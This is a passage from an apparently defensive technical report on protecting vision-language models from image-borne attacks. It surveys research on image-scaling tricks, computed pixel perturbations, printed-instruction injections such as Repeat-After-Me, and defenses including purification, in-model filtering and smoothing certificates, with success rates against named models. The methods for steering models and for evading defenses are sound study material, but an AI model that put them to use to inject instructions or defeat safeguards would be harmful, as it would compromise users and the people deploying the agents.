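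The application should show the user the sanitizer's output at its actual size, with one image pixel per screen pixel where possible. Xiao and colleagues found that web browsers can also change an attack image when they scale it for display, so a preview shrunk to fit a small window might not match what the model receives. A preview doesn't help when an agent works unattended, because no one is there to look at it.

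The sanitizer can also check for hidden text by shrinking the original with nearest-neighbor sampling and comparing the result with the averaged version. In the example of the white block, sampling gives 0 and averaging gives 239. The two versions of an ordinary photo would differ mostly along edges and in fine patterns, so a striped shirt could cause a false alarm. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes another check, in which software shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares it with the original. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that such checks can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker knows about the checks.

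These comparisons make the sanitizer partly a detector, so it can misclassify an image. An error does little harm if the sanitizer always sends the averaged version and uses the comparison only to warn the user or record a possible attack.

### What averaging leaves in the picture

If the image is resized only once, by area averaging, an attacker can no longer control the model's input by changing a few scattered pixels. The preview also lets the user see the same picture the model receives. The remedy for these two problems is well understood and takes little compute, and the newer tests don't contradict it.

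Shrinking an image usually leaves readable text readable, and it may make text hidden in a texture easier to read. The photo sorter is especially exposed to text hidden this way because it shrinks each side by a factor of 18, so it should look for text both before and after shrinking the photo. The shrunken photo can also contain faint perturbations, which an attacker can calculate for the final size. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) argues that weaknesses in scaling are most dangerous when combined with such perturbations. Averaging pixels during shrinking only makes the perturbations harder to hide in the original.

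## Disrupting faint perturbations with noise, compression and regeneration

In tests, JPEG compression stops many of the faint perturbations that can remain after an image is rebuilt and resized, and regenerating the image with a diffusion model stops nearly all of them. But most attackers in these tests hadn't prepared for these treatments. Regeneration also makes documents almost unreadable.

### How an attacker calculates a perturbation

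*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the method for a benign purpose. Its tool, ImageProtector, lets people alter their photos before posting them so that a stranger's AI model refuses to answer questions about the photos. The same calculation works for any other target answer, including a malicious one.

The attacker needs a copy of the model, a target answer and a list of questions that users might ask. Software then searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the target answer most likely:

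$$\min_{\delta} \; -\sum_{q}\sum_{k} \log p(t_k \mid x+\delta,\, q,\, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is a question and $t_k$ is the $k$-th token of the target answer. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change hard to see. ImageProtector sets $\epsilon$ to 8 gray levels out of 255.

The search starts from the unaltered image. In each round, the software calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each color value would make the target more likely. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 of these values, since each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. The software then moves each value one or two gray levels in the helpful direction and cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit.

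An attacker who knows the user's question has an advantage. When Shao and colleagues gave the software the exact question, six open models refused to answer in 95% of cases on average, compared with 86% when they gave it 50 general questions instead. The search took about 10 minutes of GPU time per image for one known question and 46 minutes for the general set. A single perturbation calculated for three models made them refuse in 90%, 80% and 80% of cases, though this test used only ten images.

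### Why faint changes work and why they can fail

Each changed value has a tiny effect, but the attacker coordinates all of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 150,528 values influence the model equally and that their effects add up. If the attacker moves every value by 8 levels in the direction that helps the attack, none of the effects cancel out. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly do, so their total is smaller by a factor of about √150,528, or 388.

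In practice, mild noise often ruins a perturbation, although it would cancel very little of the coordinated change if models really worked this way. The capacity calculation also suggested that noise would be a poor defense, since thousands of bits survived noise five times as strong as the message. Mild noise probably works because the search finds a combination of pixel values that works for one exact image, and slightly different combinations may not. The formula doesn't reward a perturbation for working after noise or compression.

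Measurements inside the models also show weak points in these attacks. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) blanked out a few neighboring image tokens at a time from an attack image for the open model Qwen2-VL. This made no difference in most positions, but it made the attack fail in a few narrow ranges. Nguyen and colleagues found that many perturbations push all the image tokens' internal values in a shared direction. Removing that direction stopped 90% of one type of attack and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%.

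Attacks that need exact wording are especially fragile. Suppose a malicious tool call has 20 tokens and the model samples each one according to its probability. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the whole call comes out right 82% of the time. If a treatment lowers that probability to 80%, the call comes out right about 1% of the time. An attack that only aims for a more positive tone can succeed with many different wordings, so the same treatment disrupts it less.

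This fragility depends partly on how the attacker searched for the perturbation. An attacker who applies the sanitizer's treatment in every round of the search can look for a perturbation that survives it.

### Fewer color levels

The simplest treatment rounds each color value to one of a few levels. The main setting is the number of levels. With eight evenly spaced levels, for example, neighboring levels are about 36 apart.

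Rounding erases a small change if the value stays closest to the same level. But if the change pushes the value past the midpoint between two levels, rounding enlarges it to 36, the gap between levels. A change of 8 has about a 22% chance of crossing a midpoint, so the average change after rounding is still 8. In a photograph with smoothly varying colors, rounding therefore makes the perturbation patchier but no weaker on average.

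Rounding works much better on a document. If the paper has a value of 240, the ink has a value of 40, and the threshold between black and white is 128, a perturbation of 8 levels can't move either across the threshold, so the output is the same as for the untouched page. The exceptions are faded print and the gray pixels along the edges of letters. If 2% of the pixels in the A4 scan at Claude's standard size lie within 8 levels of the threshold, the attacker can still flip about 24,000 of them. The comparisons of defenses below don't include this treatment, so a builder would have to test whether those pixels are enough to steer a model.

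A detector can also use such transformations by altering an image and checking how much the model's response changes. Nguyen and colleagues cite reducing color depth as one example. Similarly, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who made the self-interpreting images of stock charts, compared the vision encoder's output for an image with its output for altered copies, including compressed, blurred and flipped ones. For MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.86 for ordinary images and 0.61 for attack images. For LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the scores for the two kinds of image overlapped so much that the check might not work.

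### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. A lower quality setting means larger steps, especially for fine patterns. If the step is 40 and a perturbation adds a fine pattern of strength 15 to a flat area, rounding removes the pattern, but it would raise a strength of 25 to 40.

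Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression and two other treatments on perturbations that made MiniGPT-4 answer in a positive or negative tone. The faint perturbations changed each color value by up to 32 levels. A second version used a visible patch, where the changes didn't have to be small. The table shows how often the answers had the intended tone. With unaltered pictures, 18% of the answers were positive and 16% were negative.

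| Treatment | Faint, positive | Faint, negative | Patch, positive | Patch, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% | 54% | 33% |
| JPEG | 23% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Random noise | 66% | 32% | 55% | 32% |
| Diffusion purification | 23% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

JPEG compression reduced the success rate of the faint perturbations to about the rate for unaltered pictures, but it barely affected the patch. A patch can contain patterns much stronger than JPEG's rounding step.

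In the researchers' figures, random noise raised the share of positive answers from 44% to 66% and left the negative ones almost unchanged, which contradicts their claim that noise worked about as well as JPEG compression.

### Random noise and voting

Noise worked much better against ImageProtector than against the tone attack. Shao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 gray levels, and the refusal rate fell from over 90% to nearly zero. ImageProtector may have been easier to disrupt because it changed each value by at most 8 levels instead of 32, and because a refusal requires a much more specific answer than a cheerful tone does.

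The noise also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 92% to about 80%. This seems to be a high estimate of the loss. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used noise five times as strong, but LLaVA-1.5's score on a general test fell only from 33.0 to 31.3, and the scores of two other open models fell by about 10%. The tests differ, and Shao and colleagues drew only 100 questions from each dataset, so a builder should measure the loss on the intended task.

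Noise can also weaken a model's safety training. With random noise in the image and no attack, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers to 44% of provocative prompts, up from 35% without the noise. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning the models on noisy images, which only someone who controls the model can do.

A defender can also make several randomly altered copies of an image, run the model on each and take a vote. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothVLM, a defense of this kind against visible patches. SmoothVLM makes up to ten copies and turns a random 5% to 20% of the pixels black in each. It then sorts the model's answers by whether they carry out the attack and returns a random answer from the larger group.

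Suppose a random mask defeats the attack in 70% of copies. With ten copies, the chance that it fails in at least half of them is

$$\sum_{t=5}^{10}\binom{10}{t}\,0.7^{t}\,0.3^{10-t} \approx 95\%$$

If each mask works 90% of the time, the vote succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If each works only 40% of the time, the vote succeeds 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. Voting therefore helps only when each mask defeats most attacks on its own.

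SmoothVLM reduced the attack success rate to 0–5% on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Its answers recovered the meaning of the original picture 67–95% of the time.

Several problems limit SmoothVLM's use as a general sanitizer. In the tests, a language model sorted the answers by comparing them with the attacker's target, which a real defender doesn't know. A defender could group answers by meaning instead, but this is harder when the attack only changes the tone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to faint perturbations spread over the whole image. Processing ten copies also requires running the model ten times, but a defender can use the method with a commercial model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

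### Adding noise and regenerating the image

Diffusion purification uses the same procedure as DM-SUDS, the sanitizer for covert data. The best-known version, DiffPure, first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $n$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

The main setting is the step $t$. As $t$ increases, $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, leaving less of the picture and more noise. The diffusion model then works backward from step $t$, filling in plausible details based on what remains. If $t$ is too high, it adds details that weren't in the picture.

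Wang and colleagues consider steps 50 to 150 suitable. With a common schedule of 1,000 steps, step 50 adds noise of about 22 gray levels relative to the picture, and step 150 adds about 66. Other papers may number their steps differently, so it is better to compare settings by the amount of noise.

The noise destroys some of the attacker's information, which denoising can't restore, but the rest survives. By the capacity formula for Gaussian noise, changes of 8 gray levels across a 224 × 224 color image can still carry about 13,500 bits at step 50 and 1,600 bits at step 150. An ideal receiver could read a long instruction from that. If purification stops every attack in a test, then the model couldn't use what survived of those perturbations, but a better perturbation might still work.

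Wang and colleagues subtracted the original picture from the attack image purified at step 50 and found that the remainder resembled ordinary Gaussian noise. Before purification, attack images of three strengths made MiniGPT-4 give toxic answers to 54%, 59% and 67% of prompts. After purification, all three rates were about 45%, almost the same as for a picture with plain noise but higher than the 35% for an untouched picture. On a version of InternVL2 fine-tuned with noisy images, purification lowered the rate from 71% to 33%, close to the 30% for an untouched picture.

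### What purification costs

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a broad comparison of purification with defenses that work inside the model. They tested four open models with perturbations from four attack methods, used for goals such as inserting links and triggering tool calls. The attackers knew the model but not the defense. The researchers measured utility on thirteen benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

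| Model | ASR without a defense | DiffPure: ASR, utility kept | GTM: ASR, utility kept | AVERT: ASR, utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 0%, 68.5% | 1.8%, 90.4% | 0.6%, 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0%, 67.5% | 0.6%, 91.2% | 0.2%, 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0%, 89.3% | 0.1%, 80.3% | 0.1%, 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0%, 69.1% | 0.1%, 95.4% | 0.3%, 98.5% |

DiffPure stopped every attack, but three of the models kept only 67.5% to 69.1% of their utility. It seems to have done less harm to LLaVA because that model could hardly read documents to begin with. Without any defense, LLaVA scored 3.0 out of 100 on document questions, while the other three scored between 87 and 95. Their results are therefore a better guide for models that can read documents.

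The average also hides large differences between tasks. The next table gives Qwen2-VL's scores on some of the benchmarks.

| Task | No defense | DiffPure | GTM | AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 93.3 | 14.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Charts | 83.6 | 18.4 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| Web pages | 60.7 | 17.8 | 36.8 | 59.7 |
| Text in photographs | 84.0 | 40.5 | 72.4 | 82.6 |
| General questions (MMBench) | 85.1 | 82.7 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
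| Counting objects | 82.5 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 82.5 |

Purification barely affects tasks that depend on large shapes, such as counting objects, but it destroys small print. The diffusion model replaces fine detail with detail that is likely given its training, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the method assumes images similar to the training data. A sanitizer for documents would need a diffusion model trained on documents. Even that might not be safe, because the model could replace a digit with a plausible but wrong one.

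Zhang, Ma and colleagues give an example of such an error. A user asked for the total price of two bottles of wine, which cost $139.99 and $109.99. Without a defense, the model correctly answered $249.98, but after purification it gave an equally believable wrong answer, $233.98.

Purification also raised the average time per answer from 2.0 to 13.7 seconds in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Shao and colleagues report an increase of only 8% to 13% for one or two steps of purification, so the delay depends heavily on the set-up. But accuracy in their tests fell from 92% to 82% after one step and to 78% after two.

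Purification did have an advantage when an attack was present. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the defended model answered the user's actual question for 76% of attack images with DiffPure, 64% with AVERT and 63% with GTM. When purification succeeds, the model receives something close to the original picture, while the other two defenses give it a damaged one. For example, when asked about the breed of a dog in a picture without a dog, the model with DiffPure answered that there was no dog. With AVERT it described a dachshund, and with GTM a Dalmatian.

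### Defenses inside the model

GTM and AVERT avoid most of the damage to documents because they leave the pixels unchanged and remove only certain parts of the model's internal data.

GTM, or Gradient Token Masking, is the defense that Zhang, Ma and colleagues built on their finding that attacks depend on a few image tokens. It gives each image token $e_j$ a score:

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert \big\rVert$$

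Here $h_1$ is the model's internal state just before it produces the first token of its answer. The score measures how strongly a small change in the image token would affect the size of that state. GTM sets the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens to zero before the model answers. In the researchers' tests, this raised the time per answer only from 3.3 to 3.5 seconds.

GTM alters every image, so it works much like a sanitizer placed inside the model. In its designers' additional tests, it lowered the score on a general benchmark from 62.3 to 56.8, although they describe the loss of ordinary performance as almost nonexistent. The table above shows a much larger loss on web pages. GTM stops fewer attacks when the answer the attacker wants begins with the same word as the normal answer. In one test, 25% of such attacks succeeded, compared with 1% of the others.

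AVERT replaces an answer only if the answer depends heavily on unusual patterns in the image data or would be just as likely under an unrelated question. It finds these patterns by comparing the data that each part of the model extracts from the image with averages from 273 clean images. Because it replaces answers selectively, AVERT keeps 96% to 98.5% of the model's utility, but it takes about twice as long as the undefended model.

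Because AVERT selectively removes unusual patterns, an attacker can also try to design perturbations that still work after the removal. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-VL with perturbations of up to 16 gray levels. The attacks succeeded in 25.8% of attempts when the attacker didn't know the user's question and 22.9% (11 of 48) when the attacker did. With only 48 attempts, the true rate in the second case could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 37%.

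A second attacker, which also tried to keep the answer from looking suspicious, succeeded in 0% and 14.6% of attempts. But its perturbations were weak even without a defense, succeeding in only 0% and 16.7%. Hiding from AVERT therefore seems to require giving up much of the attack's strength, at least with the search methods the researchers tried.

GTM was also vulnerable to attackers who knew how it worked. They succeeded in 19% of attempts with perturbations of up to 32 gray levels and 32% with up to 64. These attacks aimed to make the model give forbidden answers, so the rates aren't directly comparable with AVERT's. The comparison includes no such test of DiffPure, so its 0% may look better than it would against attackers who knew how it worked.

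Like AVERT, GTM needs access to the model's internal data, so customers of a commercial service can't add it. Both defenses target perturbations and aren't meant to stop a model from following a clearly written sentence.

### What a smoothing certificate promises

All these results concern particular attacks. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomized smoothing provides one by running a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard form in 2019. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy copies receives the most common answer, that answer can't change for any perturbation smaller than

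$$\text{radius} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the color values, which range from 0 to 1. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. In the worst case, a straight boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the image separates the 99% of noisy copies with the common answer from the other 1%. A perturbation that moves the image less than that distance toward the boundary leaves more than half of the copies on the same side, so the majority answer doesn't change.

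With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so a change of this size spread evenly alters each value by 0.58/388 = 0.0015, or about 0.4 gray levels. ImageProtector's limit of 8 gray levels allows a perturbation about 21 times larger than the certificate covers. The certificate would cover an 8-level change only if the attacker altered no more than about 340 values.

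Even this small guarantee requires heavy noise and many copies of the image. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 gray levels, far more than the 5 levels that already reduced accuracy in Shao and colleagues' test. The defender must also estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, the defender needs 688 copies that all receive the same answer, and more if any of them differ.

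Free text creates another difficulty. Two correct descriptions of a beach rarely use the same words, so the defender has to reduce each answer to a choice from a fixed list. For example, software could check whether the answer recommends buying a stock, contains a link or calls a particular tool. The certificate then covers only that choice. It might guarantee that a small perturbation can't change "no link" to "link", but the rest of the answer could still change.

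A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the stable answer is correct. If the image contains a large, legible instruction and the model follows it in nearly every noisy copy, smoothing will certify the attacker's answer. The certificate doesn't cover perturbations beyond its radius, which may or may not work.

Sun and colleagues also describe SmoothVLM as certifiable, but their guarantee assumes that blacking out a certain share of a patch's pixels will defeat the attack with a probability they estimated from existing attacks. If someone finds a patch that tolerates missing pixels better, the guarantee no longer applies.

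### Matching the treatment to the job

Purification could suit the photo sorter, which needs only large shapes and main colors. It lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 2.4 points on general questions and by 1.2 on counting, so it might stay within the sorter's tolerance of 3 extra errors in 100. At the speed Nguyen and colleagues measured, purifying 800 photographs would take about two and a half hours of computing. JPEG compression would take only a few seconds, so a builder could try it first and use purification only if tests show that too many perturbations survive. Either treatment should follow the final resizing, because shrinking an image averages away much of the noise added before it.

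The receipt reader can make at most one additional error in 1,000, so it can't use purification with a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures. That purification made the AI model fail most document questions. Converting the page to black and white is better because it completely removes faint changes from clear print and background. The builder should send the AI model only the black-and-white version.

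An agent that reads screenshots needs small text and often colors, so neither treatment suits it well. If the developer runs an open model, AVERT currently offers the best measured balance. With a commercial model, mild JPEG compression is a reasonable precaution, but harsher treatment is hard to justify because perturbations calculated on open models have rarely controlled commercial ones.

When purification destroys small lettering in the photo sorter's images, it also destroys any small instructions an attacker has added. Large lettering can survive purification, so the sorter still has to find text and cover it.

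## Finding and removing text the model can read

The photo sorter can cover every word it finds, but a document sanitizer has to leave the text legible. Anyone building one therefore needs to know how often models follow printed instructions and what lowers that rate without removing the text.

### How often printed instructions work

Chen and colleagues tested their Repeat-After-Me attack on 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question about its content. The model also had a tool, such as one for paying bills, and an instruction to call it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker could add one line of text at the top of the image. An attack succeeded only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the attacker's arguments.

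Earlier attacks of this kind describe a task and try to get the model to do it instead of the user's. Repeat-After-Me instead gives the model the attacker's desired output and asks it to begin its answer with that text. This conflicts less with the user's request because the model can still answer the question afterward. One language model repeatedly rewrites the injected instruction, while another scores the target model's responses and picks the best version for the next round. With 32 versions per round and up to 50 rounds, the attacker can make up to 1,600 attempts per image.

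| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations calculated on other models (best of three methods) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| A plain-language instruction | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| The desired output, one attempt | 6% | 4% | 32% |
| The same, with wordings that had worked before | 6% | 6% | 75% |
| The same, with up to 1,600 attempts | 47% | 47% | 85% |

With 100 images per test, a measured rate of 47% could plausibly reflect a true rate from 37% to 57%. The difference between the first and last rows is much larger than that range. One perturbation method could change the pixels without limit and still never succeeded. For commercial models, then, ordinary writing is a greater danger than the faint perturbations that purification removes.

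Attacks that don't need an exact tool call work even more often. In a second test, the model's instructions included private details about a person and a rule against revealing them. The attack extracted the chosen detail in 90% of cases from Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% from the other two models.

These rates are for an attacker who knows the user's question and can practice on the same model. When Chen and colleagues moved successful lines to another image with a different question, the success rate for tool calls was 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. When they developed the lines on Claude Opus 4.7 instead of the target model, the rates were 20% and 39%.

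### Are images a weaker channel for instructions?

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, who measured a tendency in models to follow typed instructions over instructions in images. Their defense, Pictionary, uses this tendency by converting untrusted text, such as e-mails and web pages, into images of black type on white before the model reads it, while the user's request stays typed.

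In one test, the researchers hid seven fixed attack wordings in documents. Converting the documents to images lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 55% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, none of the attacks worked in image form.

The researchers then tried harder to break the defense. Two automated methods searched for better wordings, and seven human experts spent 144 hours attacking agents that handled banking tasks. The researchers replayed every attack against six models and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack worked.

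| Model | Attack delivered as text | Attack delivered as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Pictionary helped some of the smaller models a lot, but on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the difference between text and images is only one test case.

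These results give someone building an image sanitizer little reason for confidence. With Pictionary, the defender chooses the text's font, size and position, but a sanitizer has to handle images in which whoever supplied them controls all three. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues state that their method offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or scanned PDF. The rates that Chen and colleagues measured already include the effect of any tendency the models have not to follow text in images.

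An image can also succeed where typed text fails. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a chat channel where warnings surrounded every message from strangers. The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite one of its own configuration files. Typed messages alone achieved this in 0% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the rates to 90% and 100%, respectively.

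Training can also weaken a model's preference for text. In the fine-tuning test by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on three open models.

### Do newer models resist better?

The models in these tests are several versions old, and developers have reported progress since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The attacks placed instructions in third-party content and covered coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

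Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result up to that time on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later release, resistance to instructions in third-party content then improved further. Google claimed increased resistance in its Gemini 3 model card but gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat.

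None of these figures separates instructions in images from instructions in text. The image tests in OpenAI's card measure whether the model responds safely when a user combines text and images in a forbidden request. A model can reliably refuse such requests and still follow a harmless-looking line that a stranger added to an invoice.

The rates of 47% and 85% are therefore probably too high for the newest models, but the published results don't show by how much. To find out, a builder has to test images on the model the application will use, and repeat the test after every model change.

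### What hiding costs the attacker

The line in the main Repeat-After-Me test was easy to see. To find out what an attacker loses by making it less conspicuous, Chen and colleagues varied the size of the letters and the background behind the line, which ranged from black, the highest contrast, to nearly the color of the page.

| The attacker's line | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
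| Fitted to one line, highest contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Letters 16 pixels high | 43% | 24% | 82% |
| Letters 12 pixels high | 34% | 12% | 71% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 5% | 7% | 76% |
| Medium contrast | 30% | 26% | 82% |
| Low contrast | 13% | 0% | 82% |
| Nearly invisible | 0% | 0% | 77% |

On GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the attacker had to choose between hiding the text and having it work. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, hiding the text barely reduced how often it worked. Success also depended on where the text was placed. In the middle of the page, the line never worked on GPT-5.5, but it worked in 18% of cases on Claude and 63% on Gemini.

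Nagaraja and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with the older GPT-4-turbo. Bright purple text in a large font succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the wording. In a follow-up test of the eight most successful wordings, the average success rate fell from 38% at the largest font size to 0% at a third of that size. When they gave each letter the average color of the background behind it, brightened by 5 levels, the attack never worked. Brightening the color by 20 levels raised the success rate to 19%.

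A sanitizer can make text harder to hide. Suppose an attacker prints a sentence at gray level 238 on a white page, which has a level of 255. If the sanitizer converts the page to black and white with a fixed threshold of 128, the sentence disappears because both values become white. The attacker then has to use type darker than 128, which a person could notice.

Some thresholding methods can make hidden text easier to read. Document software often chooses a separate threshold for each part of the page to keep faded print legible. In a region that contains only the attacker's sentence, it might choose a threshold halfway between 238 and 255 and turn the faint letters solid black. Automatic contrast enhancement carries the same risk. A builder who needs faded print can use a lighter fixed threshold, such as 200, and test it on the palest receipts the office accepts.

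### Blurred, tiny and rotated text

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a paper by researchers at Cisco, tests how well models follow text that looks unreadable. The researchers printed 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1024 × 1024 pixels and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. The table shows how often the models complied.

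| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, letters 20 pixels high | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| The same, half the contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| The same, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| The same, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| The same, turned by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
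| Image, letters 6 pixels high | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

The user's own message told the model to obey the image, so these aren't injection rates. A failure can mean that the model couldn't read the request or that it read it and refused. The useful comparison is between rows for the same model. Halving the contrast or applying a moderate blur changed little, so mild treatments like these will not stop printed instructions. Heavy blur was much more effective, but it would ruin a receipt, and two of the models still complied with about a quarter of the requests.

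Balakrishnan and colleagues also found a way to predict these results without querying the target model. An embedding model converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, placing those with similar meanings close together. The smaller the distance between an image and the sentence printed on it, the more often the models complied. The correlations between distance and compliance ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 across the twelve font sizes. A builder could use this distance to compare sanitizer settings before running full tests.

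An attacker can use the same distance to make a model follow hidden text more often. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) started with images whose text was tiny, rotated or blurred. It then calculated pixel changes of up to 32 gray levels that moved each image closer to the sentence it contained in four embedding models. When the text was heavily blurred, these changes raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from zero to 28% of 50 cases. When the text was rotated by 90°, they raised GPT-4o's compliance from zero to 16%.

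The starting rate was zero partly because the researchers selected requests that had failed in degraded form on both GPT-4o and Claude. Some of these might have succeeded on a second try without any perturbation. That could explain Claude's increase from 0% to 8% for letters 8 pixels high, since it had complied with 10.5% of all 1,000 requests at that size. It can't plausibly explain the increase to 28% under heavy blur, where Claude had complied with only 0.7% of all requests.

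The reasons the remaining attacks failed are better evidence that the perturbations made text readable. With letters 6 pixels high, GPT-4o could not read 35 of the 50 requests. The perturbation reduced this number to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28, so only one attack succeeded. An instruction planted in an image may look harmless, such as a request to add a calendar entry, and a model that could read it would have less reason to refuse.

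Cisco's blog post *Reading Between the Pixels* warns that such images could evade filters based on optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into characters. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test any such filter. *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a Cisco manager who calls the changes to the images imperceptible, but changes of up to 32 levels could be visible as texture on a clean white page.

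The order of the steps also limits how far the experiment's results apply to sanitizers. The researchers degraded the text first and then added the perturbation. A sanitizer would run after both steps, so its compression or black-and-white conversion might destroy the perturbation and leave the text unreadable again. A document sanitizer could also erase any mark too small or blurred for its own OCR software to read. A user who needs only totals and dates would rarely need such marks, though erasing them would also remove signatures and some stamps.

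### Simple defenses against printed instructions

Chen and colleagues applied seven simple defenses to their successful and unsuccessful attack images. The table shows how often the tool-call attack still worked.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Telling the model to use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
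| JPEG compression at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding extracted text, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding all extracted text, between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Only the JPEG and resolution treatments are strictly sanitizers. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but more than half of the attacks on Gemini still worked. This fits the earlier result that the attack failed on GPT-5.5 when the letters were small but worked almost as well on Gemini. On Claude and Gemini, telling the model to treat text in images as data worked better than either pixel treatment.

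In each extraction defense, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the text from the image, and the main model received both that text and the original image. Removing an injection from the extracted text therefore didn't remove it from the main model's input. The warnings seem to have provided most of the protection. Attacks succeeded 19% to 46% of the time when the text was filtered but had no warnings, and 5% to 21% of the time when unfiltered text was placed between two warnings.

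Even these rates probably make the defenses look better than they are, because Chen and colleagues developed the attacks against undefended models and didn't adapt them to any of the defenses. The same kind of search had raised the attack success rate on GPT-5.5 and Claude from 6% to 47%. An attacker who ran it with a defense in place might undo much of the defense's benefit. The comparison also doesn't show whether the defenses made the models worse at answering the document questions.

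### Covering, painting over or extracting the text

A sanitizer has to find text before it can remove it. A text detector searches an image for shapes that look like writing and draws a box around each one. Raising its sensitivity lets it find more faint or distorted words, but also causes it to mark fences, brickwork and striped shirts as text.

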